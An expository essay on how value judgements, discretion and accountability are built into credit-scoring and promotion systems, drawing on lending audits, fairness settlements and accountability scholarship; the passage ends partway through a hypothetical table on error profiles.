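# Moral and discretionary decisions inside scoring systems: accountability, deliberation and revision in credit and promotion

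## How lending and promotion decisions came to rely on scores

Credit scoring uses recorded data about a person or firm to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. The lender runs the data through a statistical model to get a score, then approves or refuses the loan largely based on that score. Employers do something similar, though more loosely, when they rank staff for promotion by performance ratings or estimates of future potential.

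Lending and promotion decisions once rested openly on the judgement of a bank manager or supervisor. With scoring, people still have to decide which facts count, how much risk is fair and when an unusual case deserves an exception, but they make most of these decisions in advance, for all applicants at once, when they design the system. Credit has been studied much more than promotion, partly because lenders have a fairly clear outcome to predict, which is whether the borrower repays. Employers have no such agreed outcome, since colleagues can disagree for years about whether a promotion was a success.

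### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan of $10,000. She states her income, job, rent and debts. The lender adds her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, and perhaps other data such as her bank transactions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large US online lending platform, explains that lenders of this type exclude race, gender and close stand-ins for them to comply with fair-lending law. The remaining data can still include thousands of variables.

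A model turns these data into a score, a number that usually estimates a future outcome such as default, the failure to repay as agreed. The audited platform uses the cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan that it expects never to collect. For each period of the loan, it multiplies the probability of default in that period by the amount it would lose, which is the outstanding principal minus whatever it expects to recover. It then divides the sum of these results by the original loan amount. If our applicant had a 1% chance of defaulting in the twelfth month, with $7,000 outstanding and $1,000 recoverable, that month would add $60 to the expected loss, or 0.6% of the loan.

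The next step is to choose a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from yes to no. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a case from earlier fieldwork in which a US data-science team matched lenders with borrowers whose credit records were thin or damaged. The team set its cut-off at 500 and selected the people above it. The right cut-off depends on what the lender thinks each kind of mistake costs.

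Lenders also apply policy rules, fixed conditions written by people that decide or limit a case whatever the score. A lender might refuse anyone in bankruptcy or cap repayments at a set share of income, and an applicant with an excellent score can fail either rule. If she passes, the score may also determine her interest rate. The audited platform aims for a higher return on riskier loans, so a risky borrower there pays an extra margin on top of her own expected losses.

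Many applications end at this point without anyone having read them. Others, typically the large, borderline or unusual ones, go to a loan officer or to a credit committee, which decides applications jointly or sets the terms on which colleagues decide them. These reviewers have discretion, the authority to decide a case by their own judgement within limits set by rules. When they depart from what the score and cut-off recommend, lenders call it an override. A low-side override approves an application recommended for refusal, and a high-side override refuses one recommended for approval. Reviewers often base overrides on soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record as data or hard for others to verify. For instance, a loan officer may know that a baker's one bad year was the year roadworks closed the street.

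A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating its reasons. Lenders commonly build the notice from reason codes, short standard phrases that each name a factor that lowered the score. Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, covers small-business credit as well as consumer loans, according to PYMNTS's *Lenders Brace for CFPB's Underwriting Shakeup*. EMARKETER's *CFPB says AI is not an excuse for vague or unclear explanations* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, reminded lenders that they owe an accurate and detailed explanation even when an algorithm made the decision.

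### From character to statistical risk

Credit reporting in the late nineteenth century covered moral character as much as money. Agencies hired local reporters, who wrote down gossip and their own speculation about race, class, housekeeping and sexual orientation. Undark's *Are You Creditworthy?*, an opinion piece by a researcher on digital payments, describes a reporter in Buffalo who advised prudence in large dealings with Jews. The firm now called Equifax, founded in 1899, compiled files on millions of Americans, partly from information gathered by representatives of a neighbourhood welcoming service. By 1935 such judgements also covered whole districts. A map of Greater Atlanta from that year shows "hazardous" neighbourhoods in red. Many were poor or mostly home to racial and ethnic minorities, and an address in one of them damaged a family's chance of a mortgage.

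Statistical scoring became practical in the 1950s, once lenders held personal information in a form standard enough for computers. Creditworthiness then came to mean a borrower's position in a distribution of risk, and the FICO score, a three-digit number from the Fair Isaac Corporation, became the industry standard. Scoring was slow to replace loan officers. When Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, borrowers still typically applied in person to individual officers, who approved and priced the loans. Fear that these officers discriminated was a main reason for the law, which bars lenders from refusing credit on grounds such as race, gender or religion. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had already limited the information that lenders and credit bureaus could use.

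Machine learning has since widened the range of facts that lenders can use to decide on a loan. An early sign came in 2002, when J.P. Martin, an executive at the retailer Canadian Tire, compared customers' card purchases with their repayments. He found that people who bought birdseed or tools for clearing snow off roofs tended to repay, while those who bought cheap motor oil defaulted more often. Some card companies later cut the credit of customers whose statements showed charges for counselling, on the theory that depression or marital trouble predicts a lost job or a costly lawsuit. Online lenders now fit models to thousands of such variables, and in countries with few credit bureau records they use data from people's phones.

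Kenya has gone further with digital lending than any other African country, and about 32% of adults there borrow from mobile-money providers. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%, and lenders have responded with more scoring. In nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi, Mwesigwa and colleagues watched practitioners assemble data through technical and legal workarounds, interpret "risk" in several ways, and negotiate over how well a model performed. They also take up an argument by Pääkkönen and co-authors that turning uncertainty into calculable risk moves human discretion to places where people may fail to recognise it, rather than eliminating it.

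### How far automation has gone

Official figures count banks or uses of AI, not decisions. The EU's banking authority, the EBA, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate percentage for it. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter from the European Central Bank's supervisors, describe a strong rise between 2023 and 2024 in large banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring. They add that it was still unclear whether logistic regression, the formula behind many traditional scorecards, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A count of AI users could therefore leave out a bank that automates every small loan with a scorecard from the 1990s.

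The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms that answered its joint survey with the conduct regulator were using AI, up from 58% two years before. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures cover all uses of AI, including fraud checks and paperwork as well as credit.

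Some specialist lenders automate far more of their decisions than the banks do. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, no human intervenes in approval or pricing. OppFi, another US lender, told investors that its "auto-approval rate" was 79% in a fourth quarter. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* treats this as the share of applications approved automatically, but it could equally be the share of approvals that needed no human. This evidence is not enough to calculate a market-wide rate of automatic decisions, but it indicates that machine-learned scoring is spreading among large banks and that full automation is already ordinary practice at some consumer lenders.

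By late 2025, banks were using language models more for tasks around the credit decision than for the decision itself. The EBA found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, mostly for tasks such as flagging suspicious transactions and helping call-centre staff. In the credit-scoring part of ECB Banking Supervision's (2025) workshops with 13 banks, no bank reported using generative AI to score applicants; the banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it.

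### What a prediction leaves open

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of default risk does not settle whom a lender should approve. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 12% chance of default. If the lender refuses them all, it turns away about 88 people who would have repaid. If it approves them all, about 12 will default. The lender then loses money, and the borrowers who default are often left worse off than the lender because they may be pursued by debt collectors. Repayment data cannot determine how many reliable borrowers it is worth refusing to prevent one default. Someone has to decide that, and the decision is partly moral because the two mistakes harm different people.

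Credit also distributes opportunity. An essay on the morality of debt published by the IMF cites estimates that nearly 10% of people in the UK and nearly 15% in the US have too little credit history for mainstream lenders to assess. Better models and more data could help the reliable borrowers among them get loans, and could protect applicants from a loan officer's sexism or racism. But greater accuracy makes credit more expensive for borrowers whose risk used to be hidden and whom other customers in effect subsidised. The essay also raises a concern about dignity. A person who gave intimate details to a dating app did not thereby agree to let a lender judge her by them, so it may be wrong for a lender to use such details even if they predict repayment well.

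The platform audit contains the clearest example of a conflict between accurate prediction and fairness. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Coots and colleagues traced the gap to a model that overestimated women's risk. They showed that adding gender to the model would correct this error, and that adding race would correct a similar one that favoured Black borrowers. Both changes would break fair-lending law, because legislators have ruled them out for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

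The last reason to call these decisions discretionary is that some cases require exceptions. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate in advance or from past statistics, from uncertainty, which they cannot measure because it depends on things nobody anticipated. A score deals with risk, but the baker whose street was closed is a case of uncertainty if the model's data contain no closed streets. A lender that wants to treat him sensibly has to let someone override his score.

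### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a score opaque may be complaining of quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

One is secrecy. Lenders treat their models as trade secrets, and even a cooperative lender may withhold some information. The audited platform gave researchers all of its input variables but not its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same data and tested that instead. Their account of the error about women is therefore an inference about the lender's model, though a well-supported one. Disclosure solves this problem, and disclosure to an auditor or a regulator may be enough.

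It helps much less with technical complexity. A reader could have every line of a deep neural network and still be unable to say why it scored one applicant below another, which makes discrimination through proxies hard to detect. The remedy for this is a simpler model or a tool that estimates how much each variable contributed. Fair Isaac has claimed to prefer simpler models because they are easier to explain and perform about as well. Singh and colleagues write that most of the banks in the European workshops used explanation tools, but that the banks meant different things by "explainability" and a few seemed not to fully understand how some of their models reached results.

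The hardest criteria to deal with are those that nobody wrote down. Joe Deville, a researcher at Lancaster University, found that changing his phone's screen resolution seemed to change his score with some lenders. Presumably no credit manager has an opinion about screen resolution; the model picked up a pattern in past data, and that pattern became, in practice, a standard for lending. The overcharging of women is similar, since the platform had deliberately kept gender out. Human judgement has the same defect, because the old loan officer's sense of a "sound" applicant was unwritten too. Neither publishing the formula nor simplifying it is enough. Somebody has to put the criterion into words and then ask whether the lender is willing to defend it.

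### Accountability, deliberation and adaptability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Opinion in finance is divided over who that should be when AI is involved. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Among regulators, 38% put primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case, which does little to help a refused applicant know whom to ask. The survey was voluntary and covered all of finance, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between regulators and the other two groups is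 wide.

Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against before deciding. Scoring moves much of it to an earlier stage, when the scoring system is designed. The team with the cut-off of 500 turned the problem of matching borrowers with suitable lenders into one of sorting borrowers by whether they scored above the cut-off. The team did deliberate, arguing at length over whether to trust the results, but about a population. They considered an individual applicant's circumstances only as far as the chosen variables described them.

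Adaptability means that people can change criteria that prove wrong. None of the 13 European banks lets a credit or fraud model continue learning after deployment. This keeps models stable enough to audit, but it also means that a mistaken criterion stays in force until someone notices it and gets the model changed. People may not notice, since about two-thirds of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey were not monitoring their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination. Mistakes are also hard for lenders to detect because they see outcomes only for the people they approved, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A lender that wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

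## How value judgements are built into a score

Every lender has to decide what to do about applicants who have a 12% chance of default. In a scoring system, different people make parts of that decision when they choose the outcome to predict, the data to predict it from, a cut-off, policy rules and perhaps a limit on how unequal the results may be between groups. Each of these choices replaces a judgement that a loan officer once had to make, even though it can look like a technical setting.

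### The outcome to predict

A loan officer judging an applicant had several worries at once: the applicant might not repay, might pay late, might earn the bank nothing, or might be ruined by the debt. A model can learn only from an outcome recorded for each past loan, so the people who prepare the data have to choose which outcome to use.

Even "default" needs a definition. Suppose one borrower misses a payment because his employer paid him late, and catches up after six weeks, while another stops paying for good. If the lender counts anyone 30 days overdue as a defaulter, both men have defaulted, and the model may learn to give lower scores to people with irregular wages. Under a 90-day definition, only the second man has defaulted. Analysts can measure which definition gives earlier warning of losses, but not whether a late payer who catches up deserves another loan. A loan officer would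 have heard about the late wages and decided for herself, but in a scoring system whoever wrote the definition has already made that decision for every borrower.

Some lenders predict profit instead. Upstart, a US lending platform, estimates cash flow from forecasts of both default and early repayment, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report by Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored the company. Early repayment reduces the interest that investors collect, so a scrupulous borrower who repays early can be less attractive to them.

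Neither target captures hardship. A borrower who keeps up her payments by skipping meals counts as a success in both. UK rules therefore require lenders to assess whether the borrower can afford the loan as well as their own risk, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and the Regulation of Consumer Credit Markets*. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described a similar check to Mwesigwa and colleagues: if the bank thinks a customer can afford 1,500 shillings, it will lend him 1,000. Refusing loans that are likely to cause hardship protects borrowers but also excludes some people from credit. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), notes that customer-protection rules often rely on firms not making a sale, whereas the EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the risk of exclusion.

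### The data admitted

Loan officers chose which information to consider. One might ignore gossip about an applicant's marriage while another might ask for it. In a scoring system, data scientists and lawyers make this choice, and sometimes people much further from the lending decision do.

A new lender has no repayment records, so experienced credit officers write its first scorecard by awarding points for the characteristics they think matter. "Honestly, it's guesswork, but expert guesswork," a consultant told Mwesigwa and colleagues during their fieldwork in Kenya. The guesses can be badly wrong. A startup the researchers call Moonshot assumed that people who moved large sums through their accounts would repay a loan of 500 shillings, about $4, but only around 20% did. The team concluded that such customers hardly noticed the small penalties and repaid when they felt like it.

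Moonshot and its rivals reconstruct people's finances from the text messages that banks and mobile-money services send after each transaction. Someone has to sort those messages into categories. One contractor labelled 50,000 of them for a Silicon Valley startup whose instructions covered names, amounts and utilities, among other things. He suggested adding "food" and "sports betting", based on his local knowledge. A habit that many people consider a vice can thus become a column in a lender's data without any discussion of whether it should count. Moonshot also treated loan applications from several people on the same phone as a sign of fraud. But phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poor city-dwellers, whom these lenders say they want to include.

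Politicians can make the choice too. When Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund, a digital lending scheme, in 2022, existing scoring methods were excluding most of the population, so the designers left out two of the standard signals, betting and account turnover. An engineering manager at a telecoms company put the fund's repayment rate well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. The president had also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, which removed a strong reason to repay, so the missing variables do not explain the whole gap.

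Earnest, a US student-loan company, used the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with a given college, in its refinancing model until September 2017. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) announced a settlement with the company in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. In the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office alleges that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Earnest denied all the allegations but agreed never to use the variable again.

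Upstart kept using college data but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. It switched to the average income of their graduates, then adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group come out, on average, equal to the rest. A college still gets credit if its graduates earn more than the average for its own group. Upstart had decided that the income gap between the two groups of colleges should not count against anyone, but that differences within each group should still count. That position is defensible, but Upstart could not have derived it from repayment data.

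### The cut-off

Suppose the score is simply the probability of default, *p*. The lender gains *g* if the borrower repays and loses *L* if she defaults. If it approves the loan, it can expect to make (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. If it refuses, it makes nothing. Approval is therefore worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With a gain of $300 and a loss of $2,700, the cut-off is 300/3,000, or 10%. This lender gives one default nine times the weight of one repaid loan. So far it has counted only its own money, and the table shows what happens if it also counts effects on borrowers.

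| What the lender counts | Gain if repaid | Loss if defaulted | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money only | $300 | $2,700 | 10.0% |
| Also $1,300 of harm to a borrower who defaults | $300 | $4,000 | 7.0% |
| Also $100 of benefit to a borrower who repays | $400 | $2,700 | 12.9% |
| Both the harm and the benefit | $400 | $4,000 | 9.1% |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row, but different people get loans. Every lender except the one that counts only the benefit of repaying refuses the hundred applicants with a 12% risk. An applicant with an 8% risk gets a loan unless the lender counts only the harm of default. The last row shows why it is hard to infer a lender's values from its cutoff, since a lender that considers both effects sets one less than a percentage point from that of a lender that considers neither.

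Economists have a general version of this result. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a planner's preference for equity does not change how she trains an algorithm she builds herself. She should still want the best available prediction, and can express her values in how she uses it.

A loan officer could consider what default would do to a particular family. Now a risk manager or credit committee chooses one number for everybody, and that choice depends heavily on what they include in *g*. A product manager at a Nairobi bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that 20 to 30% of new mass-market borrowers default. Lenders accept this because the customers who repay come back for more loans. A manager who counts that future business will approve new applicants whom a manager counting only the interest on the first loan would reject.

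The same manager complained of scorecards that did very well in tests but still led to default rates of 15 to 30%. The tests used the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were weaker than their makers claimed, which may be right. But even an accurate Gini coefficient doesn't show where to set the cut-off for lending, and a lender with a good ranking and a lax cut-off will still approve many borrowers who default.

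### Policy rules

Policy rules can bypass this arithmetic. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest automatically declined anyone who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence). The company applied this rule at the first screening stage, before estimating the applicant's ability to repay. A loan officer might have asked how long the applicant's visa had left and what job she had lined up.

The lender may have had a reason for the rule, such as a fear that borrowers would leave the country. If so, it could have asked about visa length or checked whether repayment records supported that fear, though a lender that refuses everyone in a group can't collect repayment records for that group. Massachusetts alleged that the rule risked discriminating by national origin.

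Anyone who read Earnest's green-card rule could see whom it excluded, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, no procedure ensured that people looked. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met fair-lending standards, and the officer never received one. Earnest had also never tested its models for disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether intended or not. Compliance staff were supposed to have a say in the criteria, but the people who wrote the rules decided alone. The settlement now requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its rules with their thresholds and dates, test them every year and put a named steward in charge of them. The office also made the company promise not to build a model that reproduces the green-card rule.

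### Fairness constraints

Lawyers, modellers and regulators now have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Loan officers never faced this choice in quite the same form, because the gap appears only when someone adds up many decisions. ACPR distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and stresses that a disparity is not automatically discrimination, since calling it that requires a judgement about norms and context. Mathematics does not supply a neutral definition of fairness either. The proposed measures rest on different assumptions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic and Normative Implications of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*.

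*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examines how much accuracy models lose when the gap in approval rates between groups narrows. It compares several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, which is 0.5 for random ranking. Disparity is the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group divided by that of other applicants.

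A simple logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, so the disadvantaged group's approval rate was about two-thirds of the others', although the model did not use sensitive attributes. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but more unequal, with a ratio of 0.58. Alcarva then tried two remedies. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more influence in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back to the first, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the plain regression's.

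On these figures, fairness seems to require little sacrifice, but they come from one lender and an unreviewed preprint of July 2026, though a peer-reviewed version has since appeared in *Risks*. The regression's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.162. Lower is better, and giving every applicant the same 15.2% chance of default would score 0.129. Unless the test sample had an unusual share of defaulters, the regression ranked people usefully but got their probabilities wrong. This is a serious problem for a lender using the formula above, because if a model overstates everyone's risk, a 10% cut-off is stricter than the lender intended. The approval ratio also depends on the cut-off.

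US law makes lenders decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce disparities between groups. A court considering disparate impact asks whether a model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need. In the economists' theory, a planner could keep the same model and give a disadvantaged group a more lenient cut-off, but a US lender may not treat applicants differently by race, so it generally has to look for a different model.

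In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that Upstart's platform charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed the claim but joined the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, in appointing Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual variables were close proxies for race, but it did find a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on what trade-offs would be acceptable in adopting that model.

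The alternative did slightly worse on Upstart's measure of accuracy, and the two sides disagreed about when such a drop matters. Suppose tests put the existing model at 80, give or take 2, and the alternative at 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 is within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart would compare the two models directly and count the 1-point difference as a real loss if it were statistically significant. Upstart claimed that the monitor's proposal would unacceptably compromise its models' accuracy, on which it says its investors depend.

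Upstart has the stronger argument on the narrow statistical point, since one model can be reliably worse than another even when both are uncertain. But a reliable difference can be too small to matter, which was the monitor's concern. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because they have tuned the existing one to do well on that measure. The firm adds that a lender can hardly call a drop in accuracy unacceptable if it accepts an equal drop during routine monitoring. A weakness of the monitor's standard is that a lender with more test data might have to give up less accuracy for the same reduction in disparity, because uncertainty ranges usually shrink as samples grow. Neither standard accounts for what an extra approval is worth to the people who would get one.

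The monitor found the alternative model essentially indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone. They differed only when early repayment also counted. If Upstart had defined a good borrower simply as one who repays, much of the conflict between accuracy and equality might have disappeared.

Even how large a gap calls for action is a choice. Upstart accepted the monitor's threshold and looks for alternatives when a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. It plans to use its newest debiasing method mainly below 80%, citing operating costs. Alcarva's repaired models, at 84% and 85%, would meet the 80% threshold but not the 90% one.

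### From the case to the design

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two scholars of public administration, use the term system-level bureaucracy for an office in which the designers of a computer system hold the discretion that caseworkers once had. Discretion in lending has shifted in the same way. A Kenyan applicant who shares a phone with her sister and occasionally bets on football might be refused a loan. A contractor may have proposed the betting category, an engineer may have decided that shared phones were suspicious, and a manager may have chosen the cut-off, without any of them knowing of her or deciding to refuse her.

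That is a loss, because an officer could have asked about the sister. But human discretion also had serious faults. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on approvals and interest rates. They worked from a five-page list of factors with no policy on how to balance them, and could, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Massachusetts alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results. A designer who settles such questions once at least applies the same rule to every applicant, and can correct a mistake for all of them.

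The case also shows how a model can preserve human discretion. The state alleged that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing applicants. If so, the model was trained partly to predict how Earnest's staff had judged applicants, regardless of whether those applicants would have repaid. An underwriter's preference for certain careers could then enter the formula without anyone writing it as a rule.

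### What outsiders can inspect

A written rule is the easiest criterion to read. A scorecard with 20 weights takes more effort, and no one can understand a large machine-learned model by reading it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) accepts this but argues that it matters less than people think, because an investigator can examine a model by testing it. The investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. No one can run this test on a loan officer, who may lie about her reasons or not know them.

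A scoring system involves two algorithms that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, while the "trainer" builds the screener from past data. People make most of their choices when they set up the trainer, by deciding which outcome it optimizes for, which variables it receives and which sample it learns from. An auditor who studies only the finished screener will miss these choices.

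A language model that judges applications from written instructions would be harder to examine than either a rule or a conventional scoring model. The lender can read its own instruction to favour applicants with "stable income" but cannot tell from it whether a freelance nurse qualifies. Investigators could still test the model by altering applications, but they would also have to check whether its answer changed when they reworded an application slightly or ran the same one again. A lender that rents the model from another company usually cannot inspect its training data, and the developer did not train it specifically to predict whether that lender's borrowers repay. The model can also write a fluent reason for each decision, but that reason would need testing too, because it may not describe what led to the decision.

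Kleinberg and colleagues go further, claiming that, under proper regulation, algorithms make discrimination easier to prove and force people to be open about conflicts between values. If a college would have to accept lower first-year grades to admit more minority students, an algorithm can quantify the trade-off, and someone then has to say whether it is acceptable. They also cite a study of bail decisions in New York, which estimated that better predictions could in principle allow the city to jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. The same reasoning applies to credit, where a lender that distinguishes risks better can approve more people for the same losses.

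The Earnest case supports the argument that scoring models leave clearer evidence than discretionary decisions do. Massachusetts could name the disputed college variable and the exact day the company stopped using it. It had little beyond internal messages to document the underwriters' exceptions, because Earnest did not routinely record them. The Upstart case suggests that models also make trade-offs easier to examine. People could debate the trade-offs of a fairer model precisely only because Upstart had a model to test and let outsiders test it.

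Their argument depends, as they acknowledge, on someone keeping the training data and a record of design choices, and on investigators having access to both. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Many lenders' choices stay hidden because the safeguards are missing. Nobody can tell from a cut-off of 9.1% alone what harms and benefits lie behind it, and a model trained on old decisions repeats old preferences under a different label. Access can also come too late. Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished analysing the alternative, so the monitor could not recommend that replacement and instead recommended methods for testing later models.

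## Who answers for a scored decision, and what a refused applicant can learn

A refused applicant usually has only the lender's letter, without the lawyers, analysts and access to the model that Upstart's monitor had. If someone made a mistake, she may not know who it was.

Suppose a credit bureau confuses a woman's file with that of someone with the same name who stopped repaying a car loan. A vendor's model weights the unpaid loan heavily, the lender has set a strict cut-off, and a reviewer with forty files to clear confirms the refusal in two minutes. All four contributed to the refusal, but each has an excuse. The bureau didn't make the decision, the vendor never saw her file, the lender bought a tested product, and the reviewer followed the score.

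### Many contributors and no obvious culprit

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this pattern in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), long before lenders had machine-learned scores. She named four barriers to accountability. The first is "many hands", which means that when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find one who both caused it and was at fault. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing safety hardware and a poor response to early complaints all contributed.

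The other barriers are habits that make it even harder to find who is responsible. People treat bugs as a natural hazard of software instead of somebody's mistake. Staff blame the computer, which tends to end the conversation. Software companies claim full ownership of their products but disclaim liability for what the products do. A scoring vendor does this if it guards its formula as property but its contract makes the lender pay for any harm. Nissenbaum wanted clear standards of care for the people who build systems, and strict liability for producers, so that they would have to pay for harm even without proof of fault.

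Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the impact of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than the passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions had to take over. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

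The reviewer with two minutes per file is in a similar position. If the confused file is discovered, her employer can blame her for missing the error, though she had neither the time nor the information to find it. Whether the clerk blames the computer, as in Nissenbaum's example, or the company blames the clerk, as in Elish's, the people who designed the process and set the workload avoid blame. Elish drew her cases from aviation and nuclear power, so they illustrate a danger of human review but don't show how often lenders' staff are blamed.

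Staff may also welcome a score as a way to limit their own responsibility. In *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that people may follow a computer's answer for this reason. He adds that an organisation often deploys a system in which others have already made many of the important choices. A manager who wants to answer for a refusal may therefore not know what those choices were.

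US law requires the lender to explain a refusal. In the sample letters in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the lender tells the applicant that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the reasons. That is legally correct, but in the case of the confused file, the bureau's data caused the refusal. The woman has to get her reasons from the lender and then dispute the data with the bureau. Optional wording in the letter may refer her to a third company for questions about her score. At least the lender cannot avoid giving reasons by blaming a supplier.

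### Secrecy as a principal-agent problem

The lender and its suppliers hold most of the information that would show who was at fault, and they have reasons to keep it to themselves. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who cannot see how well the agent is doing the job. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats lenders as agents of the public for certain purposes, because the law gives them public duties, such as the duty not to discriminate, but leaves them to design the model. A lender pays the full cost of improving its model but gets only part of the benefit, since a wrongly refused applicant bears much of the harm from the mistake. The lender may therefore do too little to improve the model, and then prefer to keep that hidden.

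Calling a bank an agent of the public is questionable, because shareholders, not the public, appoint its managers. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the proper scope of such duties is disputed. But their argument can rest on two weaker claims that are hard to deny: that a lender's interests differ from those of its applicants, and that outsiders cannot see how the lender handles that difference.

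Lenders defend secrecy partly by warning that applicants will game the system by making themselves look safer than they are. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosing a factor creates a serious risk only under four conditions. The factor must be a loose stand-in for what the lender wants to know, applicants must be able to change it, the change must take little money or effort, and it must leave them no better as borrowers. Birdseed purchases, which predicted repayment at Canadian Tire, meet all four. A long record of punctual payments fails the last condition, because applicants who build one by paying on time become better borrowers.

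Lenders also claim trade secrecy, which gives an innovator time to earn back an investment before rivals copy the product. Rivals can usually shorten that time by buying the product and taking it apart. They cannot easily do this with a credit model, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender sees how the loans turned out. The lender may also have collected its data cheaply, as a by-product of ordinary business. Secrecy can therefore protect a lender for much longer than its investment justifies.

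Under the proposed remedy, lenders would first publish approval rates by group and an "error profile", which shows how often they refuse people who deserved approval and approve people who did not. These figures would not reveal the scoring formula. If the profile looked bad, the lender would have to justify it or disclose more, perhaps only to an auditor or regulator. A lender whose model makes many errors of both kinds would have almost no grounds for keeping it secret, since it contains little worth copying and gaming could hardly make it less accurate.

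Credit is a hard test for this proposal. In a hypothetical case, a model estimates everyone's risk correctly, and a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Two groups of 200 people apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% risk, all approved | 160 | 100 |
| Applicants with a 20% risk, all refused | 40 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 184 | 175 |
| Applicants who would repay but are refused | 32 | 80 |
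| Share of good borrowers refused | 17% | 46% |

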